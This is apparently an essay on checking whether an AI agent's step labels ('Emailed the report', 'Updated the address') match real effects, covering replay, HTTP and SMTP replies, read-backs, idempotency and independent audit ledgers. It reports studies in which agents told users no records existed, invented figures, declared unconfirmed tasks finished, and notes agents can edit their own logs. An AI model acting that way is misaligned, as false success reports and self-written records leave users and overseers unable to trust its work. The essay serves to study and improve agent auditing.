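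Other work removes steps instead of replacing them. It builds on delta debugging, which *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes as repeatedly cutting parts from an input that causes a failure, until removing any single remaining part would make the failure disappear. The classic method assumes that the same input always gives the same result. *TRIM* (2026) uses a similar procedure to remove unnecessary edits from coding agents' work, rerunning the tests after each removal.

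A step's label can be true even if removing the step leaves the final result unchanged. For example, if an agent creates a folder and never uses it, a label saying it created the folder is still true. To test a label, the checker has to compare the item the label names with and without the step, rather than whether the task succeeded.

Replaying the task without a step can also miss that step's real effect if another step does the same thing. If the agent exported the PDF twice, a replay that omits only one export still produces a PDF. The replay has to omit both to show that the exports mattered.

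### What a successful replay proves

In the sync case, replay gives the wrong answer. The checker restores the state from 16:41 in an isolated sandbox, where no notification appears and the sync program can't reach the office computer. The export creates the PDF when the checker runs the step, and no PDF appears when the checker leaves it out.

| Check | Finding | Verdict it suggests on "Saved the September report as PDF" |
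|---|---|---|
| Diff | A new PDF with the right contents | Supported |
| Thirty idle intervals | No new PDF in any of them | Supported, weakly |
| Trace covering all programs | The sync program wrote the PDF, and the office program wrote none | Contradicted |
| Replay with and without the step | A PDF only with the step | Supported |

The replay shows that these clicks can export the report from that state. It doesn't show that they did so on 30 September, because isolating the replay for a clean comparison also removed the notification and the rival cause. Only the trace contains evidence of who wrote the file that day. Without a trace, the checker can still support the statement "A September PDF is in Documents" and leave open whether the agent saved it.

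A failed replay can be more informative. If the restored state matches the original in every recorded detail and ten replays of the clicks never produce a PDF, something other than the clicks probably created the file. An imperfect restoration could also make every replay fail, for instance if a window opens in a slightly different place and every click misses its button.

Replay is even more limited when a step uses a remote service. If the checker repeats the step labeled "Emailed the report to the accountant" through the real mail service, the accountant gets a second email. A stand-in that returns the recorded reply avoids this, but the replay is then guaranteed to succeed. Likewise, a stand-in for the customer database would return `ok` for the address update even if the real server had discarded the change.

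Planarian avoids repeated effects only for operations it can undo. Its prototype undoes database commands by saving the old values of the rows each command changes. It rejects remote service calls that it can't reverse, so it would have blocked an email that relied on such a call from being sent in the first place.

Some databases, including Neon and Dolt, can create branches of their data. A checker could run the address update on one branch and leave it out on another, using the real database software and a copy of the real client records. This would show that the update can change the address, but the checker would still have to query the live database to find out whether it changed the live record.

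## What a service's response proves about an effect

The log entry for the address update ends with the response `ok`. Nothing else in the log is evidence that the live customer database changed. The label "Updated the client's address in the customer database" is true only if four things happened, and the `ok` directly confirms at most the first two.

| Fact | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
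|---|---|---|
| The agent's software sent the request | The recorded call | The request never reached the service |
| The service accepted it | A response that reports success | The service ignored part of it or never carried it out |
| The service stored a change | The record differs before and after | The change is in the wrong record or field |
| The change is the one the user asked for | The intended client's record has the address from the user's request | Other fields may have changed too |

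The `ok` may not come from the service. Agents usually reach a service through a wrapper, a small program that turns a tool call into a request and shortens the reply. A wrapper could return `ok` whenever the connection worked. A harness should therefore store the service's full reply, including its status code.

### What the status codes promise

Most online services reply over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and apps use to communicate with servers. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) sets out the standard, in which every reply has a three-digit status code. Codes from 200 to 299 mean that the server "successfully received, understood, and accepted" the request. Four of these codes matter most for labels.

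| Code | Meaning in the standard | Use in checking a label |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The request succeeded | Supports the effect only as far as the service understood the request |
| 201 Created | The server fulfilled the request and created at least one new resource, such as a record | Identifies the new record, so the checker knows what to read back |
| 202 Accepted | The server has taken the request but not finished processing it, and may never act on it | Leaves the effect undecided |
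| 204 No Content | The server fulfilled the request and has no content to return | Often the reply to a "save" in a document editor |

A 200 reply to an address update may include the new address without proving that the database holds it. Fielding and colleagues define the content of such a reply as the status or results of the action, which need not be the stored record. A service could copy the address from the request into its reply.

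The HTTP specification describes status code 202 (Accepted) as "intentionally noncommittal". HTTP has no way to send a second status code when the work finishes, so the reply should point to a page where the client can follow the work's progress. The calendar's `accepted` in the September log may be this kind of reply. If so, the checker has to look at the calendar again later.

The standard doesn't guarantee that a service uses the status codes correctly. Some services return 200 with an error message in the body, and a wrapper that checks only the code would report the error as `ok`.

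### Requests accepted without being understood

Silent failures, where a call reports success but doesn't have the requested effect, can also happen in searches. A service can return HTTP 200 with results for a different query from the one the agent sent.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, looked for such failures in commercial services from 27 vendors. Their method compares three calls that differ in one parameter:

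- Call C leaves the parameter out.
- Call A gives it a valid value.
- Call B gives it a slightly wrong value of the kind a language model might write, such as a synonym or a different number format.

A program compares the number of results and the first five rows. If B returns an error, the service has reported the failure. If B matches A, the service processed the variant correctly. If B matches C, the service ignored the parameter without reporting an error. If B is empty while A is not, the service treated the value as one that matches nothing. In any other case, it treated the value as something else.

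One service searches for people by seniority and employer size. It takes the size range written with a comma, so "51,200" means 51 to 200 employees.

| Call | Seniority | Employees | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | `vp` | left out | 160,884 |
| A | `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| B | `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |

All three calls returned 200 with no error. B and C have the same count because the service discarded the malformed range and searched companies of every size. Nobody could tell this from B alone, since 160,884 is a plausible number of vice presidents. In a fourth call, with the correct range but `vice_president` instead of `vp`, the service returned zero results.

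Whether a service reports a failure depends largely on how it publishes its rules. Some rules are machine-checkable, such as a list of permitted values in the service's schema, the formal description of its parameters. Others are stated only in prose. Excluding variants that the services interpreted correctly, all 111 wrong values that broke machine-checkable rules produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke prose-only rules failed silently.

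The perfect score shows how well a validator works when it has a complete schema, but very little about how the vendors would have behaved without it. Li and colleagues reached every vendor through Monid, a company that offers many services through one account and with which they are affiliated. Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 honest errors before those requests reached a vendor. Complete schemas are uncommon. In 2,501 public service descriptions, only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters had any machine-checkable rule.

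Li and colleagues then gave 12 models ordinary search tasks on some of these services. In 94 runs the model ended up with an empty result. It tried a different value, which counted as noticing the problem, in 11 of those runs (12%), but never found the right one. In 41% of the 94 runs the model told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. Most answers included some hedge, so the count of 11 may leave out runs where the model had doubts but didn't search again.

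A label for one of these steps, such as "Found no security engineers", would be false or at least unsupported. Repeating the search without the filter helps distinguish an empty category from a misunderstood value, but the agent must not then report the unfiltered result as though the filter had worked. One model dropped its filter after two failed attempts and received 42,619,384 rows.

The three-call test also misses errors where the agent makes a valid call that doesn't match the user's request. A car-sales service describes the condition of a vehicle as "used or new", although it also accepts a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used cars in all 23 attempts. The service answered those searches correctly, so comparing calls doesn't reveal the error. A checker has to compare the call with the user's request. An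 agent could make the same kind of substitution in a write, for example by marking a client "inactive" because the documentation doesn't mention "on hold".

Information can also disappear between the service and the agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited 15 biology databases that agents can use through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. They defined silent failure more broadly, as any apparently successful call whose reply is inadequate for the task but gives no sign of it. For example, a reply might contain only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records".

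Manual checks confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 arose in a database's API and 25 in ToolUniverse's wrappers. The tests targeted suspected problems, so the count doesn't measure how often ordinary calls fail. The wrapper failures show that a wrapper can mislead a checker even when the service behaves correctly. To verify the label "Exported all the client records", for instance, a checker needs to compare the number of rows in the file with a total from the service itself.

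### Testing an answer with further queries

Some wrong answers contradict other answers from the same service. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) uses such contradictions to test search results without knowing the right answer. The researchers first probed 15 public research services and found silent faults in 11. Ten of the services ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

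Their system, SilentGuard, runs in the harness. Whenever an agent asks for a filtered count, SilentGuard sends two more queries and tests an identity. For two conditions A and B, with N for the number of matching records, it is

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the owner's customer database has 100 clients in Leeds, and 30 of them have an unpaid invoice. The agent asks for the number of Leeds clients with unpaid invoices.

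| Query | Working service | Service that ignores the invoice filter | Service that counts part-paid invoices as unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, unpaid | 30 | 100 | 45 |
| Leeds, not unpaid | 70 | 100 | 55 |
| Sum of the two | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Leeds | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The identity fails for the service that ignores the filter, because the two counts add up to 200 instead of 100. It holds for the service in the last column, which gives the wrong answer consistently. The identity can also fail for a correct service. If five Leeds clients have no payment status, the service might leave them out of both counts, and the sum would be 95.

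Dip and colleagues tested what an agent does when the identity fails. They planted silent faults in local services and asked the agent counting questions with known answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers for seven open-weight models and three versions of GPT-5.6.

| What the harness does | Seven open-weight models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
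| Nothing | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warns it and permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withholds the failed result | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A warning had almost no effect on the open-weight models, even though many of their wrong answers mentioned it. GPT-5.6 Sol usually acted on the warning, but Terra and Luna often didn't, so using a better model doesn't guarantee that a warning will work.

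Withholding the result prevents wrong answers mainly because the models then give no count. Under these faults, the open-weight models said the count could not be determined in 95.8% of runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The low error rate also applies only to faults that the identity can detect. On six fault types that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing the method, the harness alone reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%.

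If a check on a step label fails, the harness itself should mark the label as undecided or contradicted, which is the equivalent of withholding a result. Warning the model that writes the labels would probably work less well, though nobody has tested this on labels.

SilentProbe and SilentGuard both concern reads, but most claimed effects are writes. Dip and colleagues list a check for writes, in which a later read must return what the agent wrote, but they didn't test it. Neither study measured how often a service reports success for a write it hasn't stored.

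Li and colleagues sent five search services a parameter that their schemas didn't include. One rejected it, and the other four ignored it and returned normal results. If the customer database also ignores unknown parameters in updates, a call with the field name misspelt as `adress` would return `ok` and leave the client's address unchanged at 9 Station Road.

### Reading the record back

A read-back, which queries the database again after the write, is the most direct test of the address label. Suppose the client is a firm called Harcourt Joinery. The checker's queries and the agent's update would look like this:

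```
checker  crm.find_client(name="Harcourt Joinery")
         → id 2071, address "9 Station Road"
agent    crm.update_client(id=2071, address="14 Mill Lane")
         → ok
checker  crm.find_client(name="Harcourt Joinery")
         → id 2071, address "14 Mill Lane"
```

The two reads together support the label, because the address was different before the update and is right afterwards.

The checker searches by the name in the owner's request rather than the number in the agent's call, so that it doesn't approve an update to the wrong client. If the name matches more than one record, such as a customer record and a supplier record for Harcourt Joinery, the label remains undecided until the checker can determine which one the owner meant.

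Caches can also cause errors. A cache stores replies so that it can answer repeated requests without contacting the server, and the HTTP standard lets caches reuse many 200 replies unless the server forbids it. The checker has just read the record to establish the old address, so a cache may return that same reply after the update, and the checker would then reject a true label. A cache can also reuse a "not found" reply (code 404), which could make a newly created record seem missing. Adding `Cache-Control: no-cache` to the request tells caches to confirm with the server before reusing a stored reply.

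Some services also attach a version tag, called an ETag, to each record. According to Fielding and colleagues, a tag in a 200 reply to an update belongs to the new version of the record. If the read-back has the same tag, the checker is looking at the version the agent's request produced. A different tag suggests the record has changed since, perhaps because another user edited it.

A 404 reply doesn't prove that a record was deleted, because a server can also return 404 to avoid disclosing that a record exists. If the agent's login expired just after the step labeled "Deleted the duplicate client", the server might return 404 for a client record that still exists. As with an empty search result, the checker can guard against this by using the same login to look up a record known to exist.

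A read-back covers only the fields in the reply. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* that a field missing from a reply may still exist, and may have changed. In their example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee also changes its priority, which the agent can't see. A later transfer that looks allowed then breaks a company rule.

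The customer database might similarly keep a delivery address that `find_client` doesn't return. The read-back would support the label "Updated the client's address" if "address" means the main address, but would leave it undecided if the owner meant the delivery address.

Exact text comparison can reject a correct update because many services reformat or add to the text they receive. "14 Mill Lane" may come back as "14 Mill Ln" or with a postcode added. The checker needs rules that allow for such differences, but loose rules could accept a wrong address, since 14 and 14A can be different homes.

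A read-back through the agent's own wrapper can repeat the wrapper's faults. For example, the wrapper may return a local copy that already contains the new address instead of the service's record. Calling the service directly avoids that problem, but the answer still comes from the service that made the change. Testing that answer requires a record kept by another party.

### When the reply never arrives

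Sometimes the agent sends a request and gets no reply before its time limit. The request may have been lost on the way, the service may have failed before storing the change, or the service may have stored the change but its reply was lost. The log looks the same in all three cases, so the label is undecided. The log also doesn't support an agent's claim of "Update failed" after a timeout.

Cua's *Verify a desktop action*, a guide for developers of desktop agents, shows how to check an action's effect on one computer. Its example program types a random value into a web page, then queries a separate URL to find out what the page received. If the typing call times out, the program checks for the value instead of typing it again. If the value is there, the action worked. Otherwise, the program reports a failure. Because the value is random, it won't be confused with older data, as a real address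 could be.

A missing value on a remote service is weaker evidence, since the request may still be queued. The checker can mark the label as contradicted only after confirming that the request can no longer take effect.

Agents often send the request again instead of checking. This is harmless for some operations and costly for others.

| Step | Result if the first request worked and the agent repeats it |
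|---|---|
| Set the client's address to 14 Mill Lane | Usually the same address as before |
| Create a reminder for Monday | Two reminders |
| Email the report to the accountant | Two emails |

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same intended effect as doing it once. Setting an address is idempotent, although a repeat could overwrite a correction a colleague had made in the meantime. Create and send operations usually aren't idempotent. Dip and colleagues found that a crude policy of sending every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times with SilentGuard.

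Repeats can also happen without the agent, because browsers and other software between the agent and the service sometimes resend a request when a connection breaks. Nottingham, a co-author of the HTTP standard, wrote in an earlier draft on retries that no web application can rely on HTTP's rules to prevent this, and that applications have to detect duplicates themselves. One call in the harness's log may therefore correspond to two requests at the server. For "Scheduled a reminder for Monday", a checker should count the matching reminders instead of stopping at the first.

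The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique code that the client attaches to a request. The server stores the code with the result. If another request arrives with the same code, the server returns the stored result instead of repeating the operation. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes a standard way to send such keys and was still a draft in October 2026. In the 2025 version, Jena and Dalal explain that the key can add fault tolerance to methods such as POST, which clients often use to create things.

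The idempotency key must stay the same across retries. If an agent makes a new call after a timeout and its software generates a new key, the server will treat the call as a new request. The protection against duplicates also ends when the server deletes its old keys.

Retrying a request with the same key is a poor substitute for reading the state back. If the first request never arrived, the retry carries out the operation, which makes the label true instead of testing whether it already was. A read-only query doesn't change the state, and it can let the owner decide whether to try again.

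Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested whether agents check before they move on. They gave 15 open-weight models 12 tasks that require a change, such as booking a train, issuing a refund or posting invoices. The first attempt at the key operation returned "submitted", "pending" or "processing", with a note that the result was unconfirmed. Unlike in a timeout, the agent receives a reply, but it is left with the same uncertainty.

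Each model attempted each task twice, once where the operation had taken effect and once where it hadn't. The service's reply was the same both times, so the agent could find out only by querying the system, for example by listing the traveller's bookings.

| Version of the task | Completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 70 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, operation took effect | 67 of 180 |
| Unclear reply, operation did not take effect | 14 of 180 |

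The unclear reply did little harm when the operation had worked, but most agents failed when it hadn't. Even the two strongest models each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with ordinary replies but only 11 and 12 of 24 with unclear ones.

The agents' next steps explain much of this. They received the unclear reply in 310 runs. In 63 of these they successfully queried the affected item before any retry, and in 12 they retried first. In the other 235 they did neither successfully, and in 214 of those they submitted their work as finished. Among the 235 runs, they completed the task in 52 of the 119 where the operation had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it hadn't.

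Zhu and colleagues sorted the runs into these groups after seeing the results, and each model had only one run per version of a task. All the models were small enough to run on a workstation or a single graphics card, so the leading commercial models may check more often. The scores also cover whole tasks, not labels. But if an agent had written "Issued the refund" right after the reply "pending", the label would have been true in one version and false in the other, even though the logs were identical up to that point.

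## Effects on remote systems and the need for an independent record

The label "Emailed the report to the accountant" describes a change in a mailbox that neither the owner nor the agent can open, so the checker can't read the result back as it could with the address update. It has to use the records that mail programs and servers make along the route, each of which covers only part of it.

### From the outbox to the accountant

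| Stage | Record | Who writes it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the outbox | The list of messages waiting to go | The owner's mail program | The message never leaves the computer |
| Accepted by the first mail server | The server's reply and its log | The owner's mail provider | A later server refuses or discards the message |
| Delivered | The receiving server's log, and the lines it adds to the message | The accountant's mail provider | The message goes to the spam folder |
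| Opened | A read receipt | The accountant's mail program | The accountant never opens the attachment |

Mail servers pass messages to each other using SMTP, a standard in which every reply has a numeric code. Code 250 after the end of a message means the receiving server has accepted it. The server must then deliver the message, keep trying if the problem is temporary, or send the sender a failure notice (Klensin, 2008). *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a revision approved by the standard's publisher, the IETF, calls this a "formal handoff of responsibility".

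A 250 reply therefore supports the label "Handed the email to the mail server" but doesn't show whether the accountant received it. If an email has several recipients and the server finds that it can deliver to only some of them, it must still give a positive reply and then report the failures separately. If the agent works in webmail, the owner's machine may receive only a notice on the page, not the 250 code.

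The absence of a failure notice is weak evidence that a message was delivered. A server may keep trying for four or five days before it gives up. Some servers also discard suspicious mail without telling the sender. Klensin calls this "extremely dangerous" but acknowledges that it is permitted in practice.

The best evidence of delivery comes from the accountant's side. Each server on the route adds a "Received" line with its name and the time to the top of the message, and must leave the earlier lines unchanged. *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026) warns that these lines are easy to create and don't deserve automatic trust. The lines from the accountant's own server are the safest to trust, because a forger upstream can only add lines below them.

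A sender can also ask for a report of successful delivery. The RFC Editor's *An Extensible Message Format for Delivery Status Notifications* defines fields for the reporting server, the recipient, the action and the status, which is nearly everything a checker needs. But Klensin and Murchison note that few mail systems support such requests.

Read receipts are even less reliable. *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017) allows the recipient's mail program to ignore a request for one. It strongly recommends asking for the recipient's consent, with "don't send" as the default, so a missing receipt is almost no evidence that the email went unread. The contents of a receipt that does arrive need checking, since it may report that the recipient deleted the message without displaying it. If the accountant forwards the email, a receipt can also come from the person who received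 the forwarded copy.

### Why checks along the way are not enough

It is tempting to treat a series of successful handoffs as proof of the whole journey. In 1984, Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explained why this fails, using the example of copying a file from computer A to computer B:

1. A program on A reads the file from the disk.
2. It passes the file to the network software, which splits it into packets.
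3. The network carries the packets to B.
4. Software on B hands the data to the receiving half of the program.
5. That program writes the file to B's disk.

A perfectly reliable network would protect only the third step. A's disk could still return bad data, a program on either machine could copy it wrongly, or B could crash before it finished writing. To catch such errors, B reads its stored copy back from the disk after the transfer, computes a checksum (a short number calculated from the file's contents) and sends it to A. The transfer counts as complete only if this checksum matches that of the original file.

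Saltzer and colleagues describe a failure of the other approach. A network at M.I.T. checked every packet on each hop between gateways, the computers that joined its parts, and programmers assumed that this made transfers safe. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million it passed, which corrupted source files of an operating system. The files' owners had to compare them with old printed listings by hand. At that rate, roughly one in six copies of the owner's 184 KB PDF would have arrived damaged, even though every check between gateways passed.

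The same argument applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement to the sender whenever it delivered a message to the receiving computer. These acknowledgements were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving application could report whether that had happened.

A 250 reply resembles the ARPANET's acknowledgement. For the third label, a record from the accountant's mailbox would be equivalent to "I did it" if it showed a message whose attachment has the same hash as the owner's PDF. The accountant's reply, such as "Thanks, I have the September report", would be less exact but good enough for most purposes.

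How far the checker must trace the message depends on the verb in the label. For "Sent the report", the end point is arguably the first server, while for "Delivered the report" it is the accountant's mailbox. Saltzer and colleagues warn that choosing the end points takes care, but they also accept that checks along the way save time. If the first server has refused the message, the checker can contradict either label without contacting the accountant.

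### Recording the call and recording what was in it

A record from the right place can still lack the facts needed to check a label. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in a record, from fidelity, which depends on whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct each action. In the paper's example, a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data it returned, so the log has good coverage but poor fidelity.

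They also prove that if deciding whether an agent followed a rule requires a certain field, and no relevant entry contains it, the question is undecidable however many events the log holds. A mail log that lists every message the owner's firm has ever sent, but not the recipients, can't show whether one went to the accountant. A log with recipients but no attachment details could support "Emailed the accountant" but not show whether the email included the report.

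Recording the details need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules and stores its full arguments in signed entries. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

That would help with a call such as `send_email(to, attachment)`, but not with the September email, because the log of clicks and typed text contains neither the accountant's address nor the name of the attached file. Those values existed only in the mail program and on the servers, so they have to come from one of those places.

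### One email and every email

How complete an outside record must be depends on the claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented teaching example in which a firm, whose agent summarises documents and emails them, claims that "a person approves every external email".

To make the claim testable, Zhao limits it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must match a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. Three logs are relevant: one written by the agent itself, an authorization server's log of grants, and a mail gateway's log of deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway, which computes each attachment's hash itself.

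| Email | What the records contain | Finding for that email |
|---|---|---|
| `tx-19` | All three agree on the recipient and the hash, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | It met the policy |
| `tx-23` | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway logged the delivery, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | It broke the policy |
| `tx-31` | The agent's log has no grant reference, and the grant log for that hour is lost | Undecided |
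| A fourth email | The gateway logged it, but the agent's signed log lists only three | Undecided, because a person could have used the same account |

The email `tx-23` alone contradicts the whole claim. Even without it, the claim would be unsupported until someone had matched every March delivery to a grant.

A short lemma explains why, by the same reasoning that leaves a label undecided when the records fit both a true and a false version of events. Let r(w) be the records that a history of events w leaves behind. If

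r(w₁) = r(w₂)

and the claim is true in w₁ but false in w₂, a checker that has only the records must give both histories the same verdict, and the only safe one is undecided.

Suppose the checker has only a log written by the agent and its operators, and it lists two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out. The log would be the same in either case, so it can't support a claim that every email complied. The same is true of any log written only by the party under audit. Signing the log doesn't help, because omitting an email leaves every signed entry unchanged.

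"Emailed the report to the accountant" is a claim that one event occurred, so omissions elsewhere don't matter. The requirements are almost reversed:

| Claim | What supports it | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emailed the report to the accountant | One trustworthy entry with the right sender, recipient and attachment | A complete record of outgoing mail with no such entry |
| A person approved every external email | A complete record of outgoing mail, with an approval for each message | One email without an approval, given a complete record of approvals |

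("Emailed the report only to the accountant" belongs with the second row, like other claims that nothing else happened.)

Zhao's model assumes that the agent's side may leave actions out of its log but never records one that didn't happen, so the log could support the claim that the agent sent one email. I think this assumption is too strong for step labels, since a log can contain a click on "Send" that sent nothing. Without it, the lemma applies to a single email as well, because the same log fits a history where the message was sent and one where it wasn't. One entry from the mail provider can still be enough to support a claim about a single email, but a claim about every email needs a record that no email can bypass.

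The outside record also has to be one the agent can't edit. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents run with their user's full authority by default and write their own audit logs. An agent with the owner's login can edit whatever the owner can, including the Sent folder, so the mail provider's server log is a safer record.

### Comparing two records in both directions

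Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, measured how much a second record helps. They first checked 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three had only a log that the framework itself writes and can add to but not rewrite. A language model classified the frameworks by reading their source code. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found none that qualified, but people did not check this particular finding.

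Records written by one party have gaps even when no one tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped content for this or a similar reason in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and each of those logs looked complete.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether readers could notice a false record. They copied 115 records of coding tasks and changed each copy in one place, by leaving something out, rewording something or adding something that hadn't happened. Readers saw one record at a time and judged whether anyone had altered it.

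| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, but it missed about half of the alterations. Gemini flagged more of them, but it also rejected two in five clean records. Dai and colleagues had revised the alterations until a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copy even with both versions side by side, so cruder changes would probably be easier to notice.

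The models were much better at identifying what had gone wrong in a run, naming the fault in 74% to 91% of cases. A reader can therefore explain a session convincingly from its log without being able to tell whether the log is true. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words.

For the second record, Dai and colleagues ran each harness in a sandbox that kept its own ledger. The ledger contained every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. The harness couldn't write to it. A program then compared the two accounts in both directions:

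- An entry in the ledger but not in the harness's record is an omission.
- An entry in the harness's record but not in the ledger is an addition or a rewording.

In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It did find missing tool calls in 15 of the 84, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped them. An earlier test on five record formats caught 109 of 115 alterations. That test allowed exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately write itself. With only the exceptions named in advance, 37 of 115 clean records were flagged. Adding exceptions after reading the records cut this to one. A comparison therefore needs rules suited to each log format, and a good score on familiar records may not carry over to new ones.

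These figures measure only whether a log matches what passed through one machine, not whether labels describe remote effects correctly. If a mail program on that machine sent the September report, the ledger might show that the program ran and exited normally, but not what the accountant's server did with the message. A ledger of messages can also contain a false statement made to the model. In 11 runs, the harness misreported a failed software test both to the model and in its own record, so the ledger's messages contained the same error. The ledger's process records revealed the error every time because they included the test's exit code.

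For email, the mail provider's log can serve as the second record. Suppose the provider logs recipients and attachment hashes, as Zhao's gateway does, and the session included one more label, "Emailed the invoice to Harcourt Joinery".

| Provider's log | Step label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:47, to the accountant, same hash as the September PDF | "Emailed the report to the accountant" | Supports sending, and leaves delivery open |
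| 16:49, to a supplier, same hash as the client list | None | An email that the labels don't mention |
| No entry | "Emailed the invoice to Harcourt Joinery" | Contradicted, if all mail goes through this provider and the log is complete |

The owner, rather than the agent, may have sent the email to the supplier, since the log shows only which account it came from. The owner may also have sent the message logged at 16:47, though its timing and attachment make the agent the likely sender. Giving the agent its own account, or having the provider log which program sent each message, would resolve both uncertainties.

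### What no available record reaches

Some effects leave no record the owner could obtain. The accountant may open the PDF and misread the total, or print it and leave it on a train. A read receipt can show that a mail program displayed the message, but not that a person read it. For each claim, Zhao lists such matters as impossible to verify, including what people understood when they approved an action.

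Copies make labels about removal particularly hard to check. "Deleted the client list from the shared folder" can be true while colleagues still have copies in their downloads, backups and forwarded emails. No query to the folder's server can find those copies. The checker would have to leave the label "Removed all copies of the client list" undecided, because the records would look the same if somebody had kept one.

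Keeping a second record also creates another copy of the data. The ledger in *Hearsay* needed about as much storage as the records it checked, or 2.78 times as much in the form that Dai and colleagues used. More importantly, it held everything the harness sent to the model. In an office, this would include every client file that the agent had read. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how investigators may collect, keep and redact evidence. Klensin and Murchison point out that an email's "Received" line can reveal a recipient's address, and that leaving the address out can hint that someone else received a blind copy.

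Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the decision requires and limiting who can see them and for how long. For the September email, these are the sender, the recipient, the time and a hash of the attachment. The hash lets the checker match the email to the PDF without storing another copy of the report, although anyone who already has the file could use the hash to confirm that the owner sent it. Checking a claim about every email requires much more data, including the owner's private messages if the agent shares the owner's account.

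## Effects that arrive after the step has ended

The agent requested the reminder on Wednesday 30 September, and the calendar returned `accepted`, but the reminder should not appear on the owner's screen until Monday. Checks on Wednesday and Monday would examine different states, so they can give different verdicts on the same label. Most other effects also lag behind the actions that cause them, usually by much less.

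| Cause of the delay | Usual scale | How a check wrongly contradicts a label | How a check wrongly supports a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the screen | Fractions of a second | It captures the screen before the new window appears | It captures the screen before the error message appears |
| Uploads and background jobs | Seconds to minutes | It looks while the file is still on its way | It finds the file's name in a list, but the upload later fails |
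| Copies of a database catching up | Often seconds | It reads a copy that still has the old value | It reads a copy that has missed a later change |
| Scheduled and conditional actions | Hours to days, or never | It looks for the result before the result is due | It treats the schedule as proof of the result |
| Effects that someone undoes | Any time | It looks after the reversal, although the label was true when written | It looks before the reversal, and the user relies on the verdict afterwards |

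### Letting the screen settle

The simplest way to catch late effects is to wait a fixed time after each action. *EchoPath* records an agent's work on a desktop to replay it later. It takes a screenshot before each action and another after a short settling interval. An interval long enough for a menu may be too short for a large spreadsheet. Lengthening it to suit the spreadsheet wastes time on every click and gives other programs longer to make their own changes.

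A harness can wait until the screen stops changing, or until the browser has no unanswered network requests. This adapts to slow programs, but an animated advert can keep the screen changing indefinitely, so the wait needs an upper limit. The screen can also stop changing while a server is still processing an upload.

EchoPath's verifier, a vision-language model, compares the two screenshots and chooses one of four outcomes. The last column below adapts the outcomes to step labels and is not part of EchoPath.

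| Outcome | EchoPath's rule | Verdict on a label |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The expected outcome is visible, or other evidence proves it | Supported, if the expected outcome is the claimed effect |
| Progressed | The interface has visibly moved towards the outcome, for example to a loading page or a save dialog | Undecided |
| Pending | The operation seems to be settling, and nothing clearly blocks it | Undecided, with another check to follow |
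| Blocked | The screen is unchanged, the wrong window or an error message is in the way, or there is direct evidence of failure | Contradicted only with direct evidence of failure |

The rules also forbid the model from inferring success from a program's icon, a running program, or assumed keyboard focus. For edits to exact text, the model must look for extra or missing characters and signs of unsaved work.

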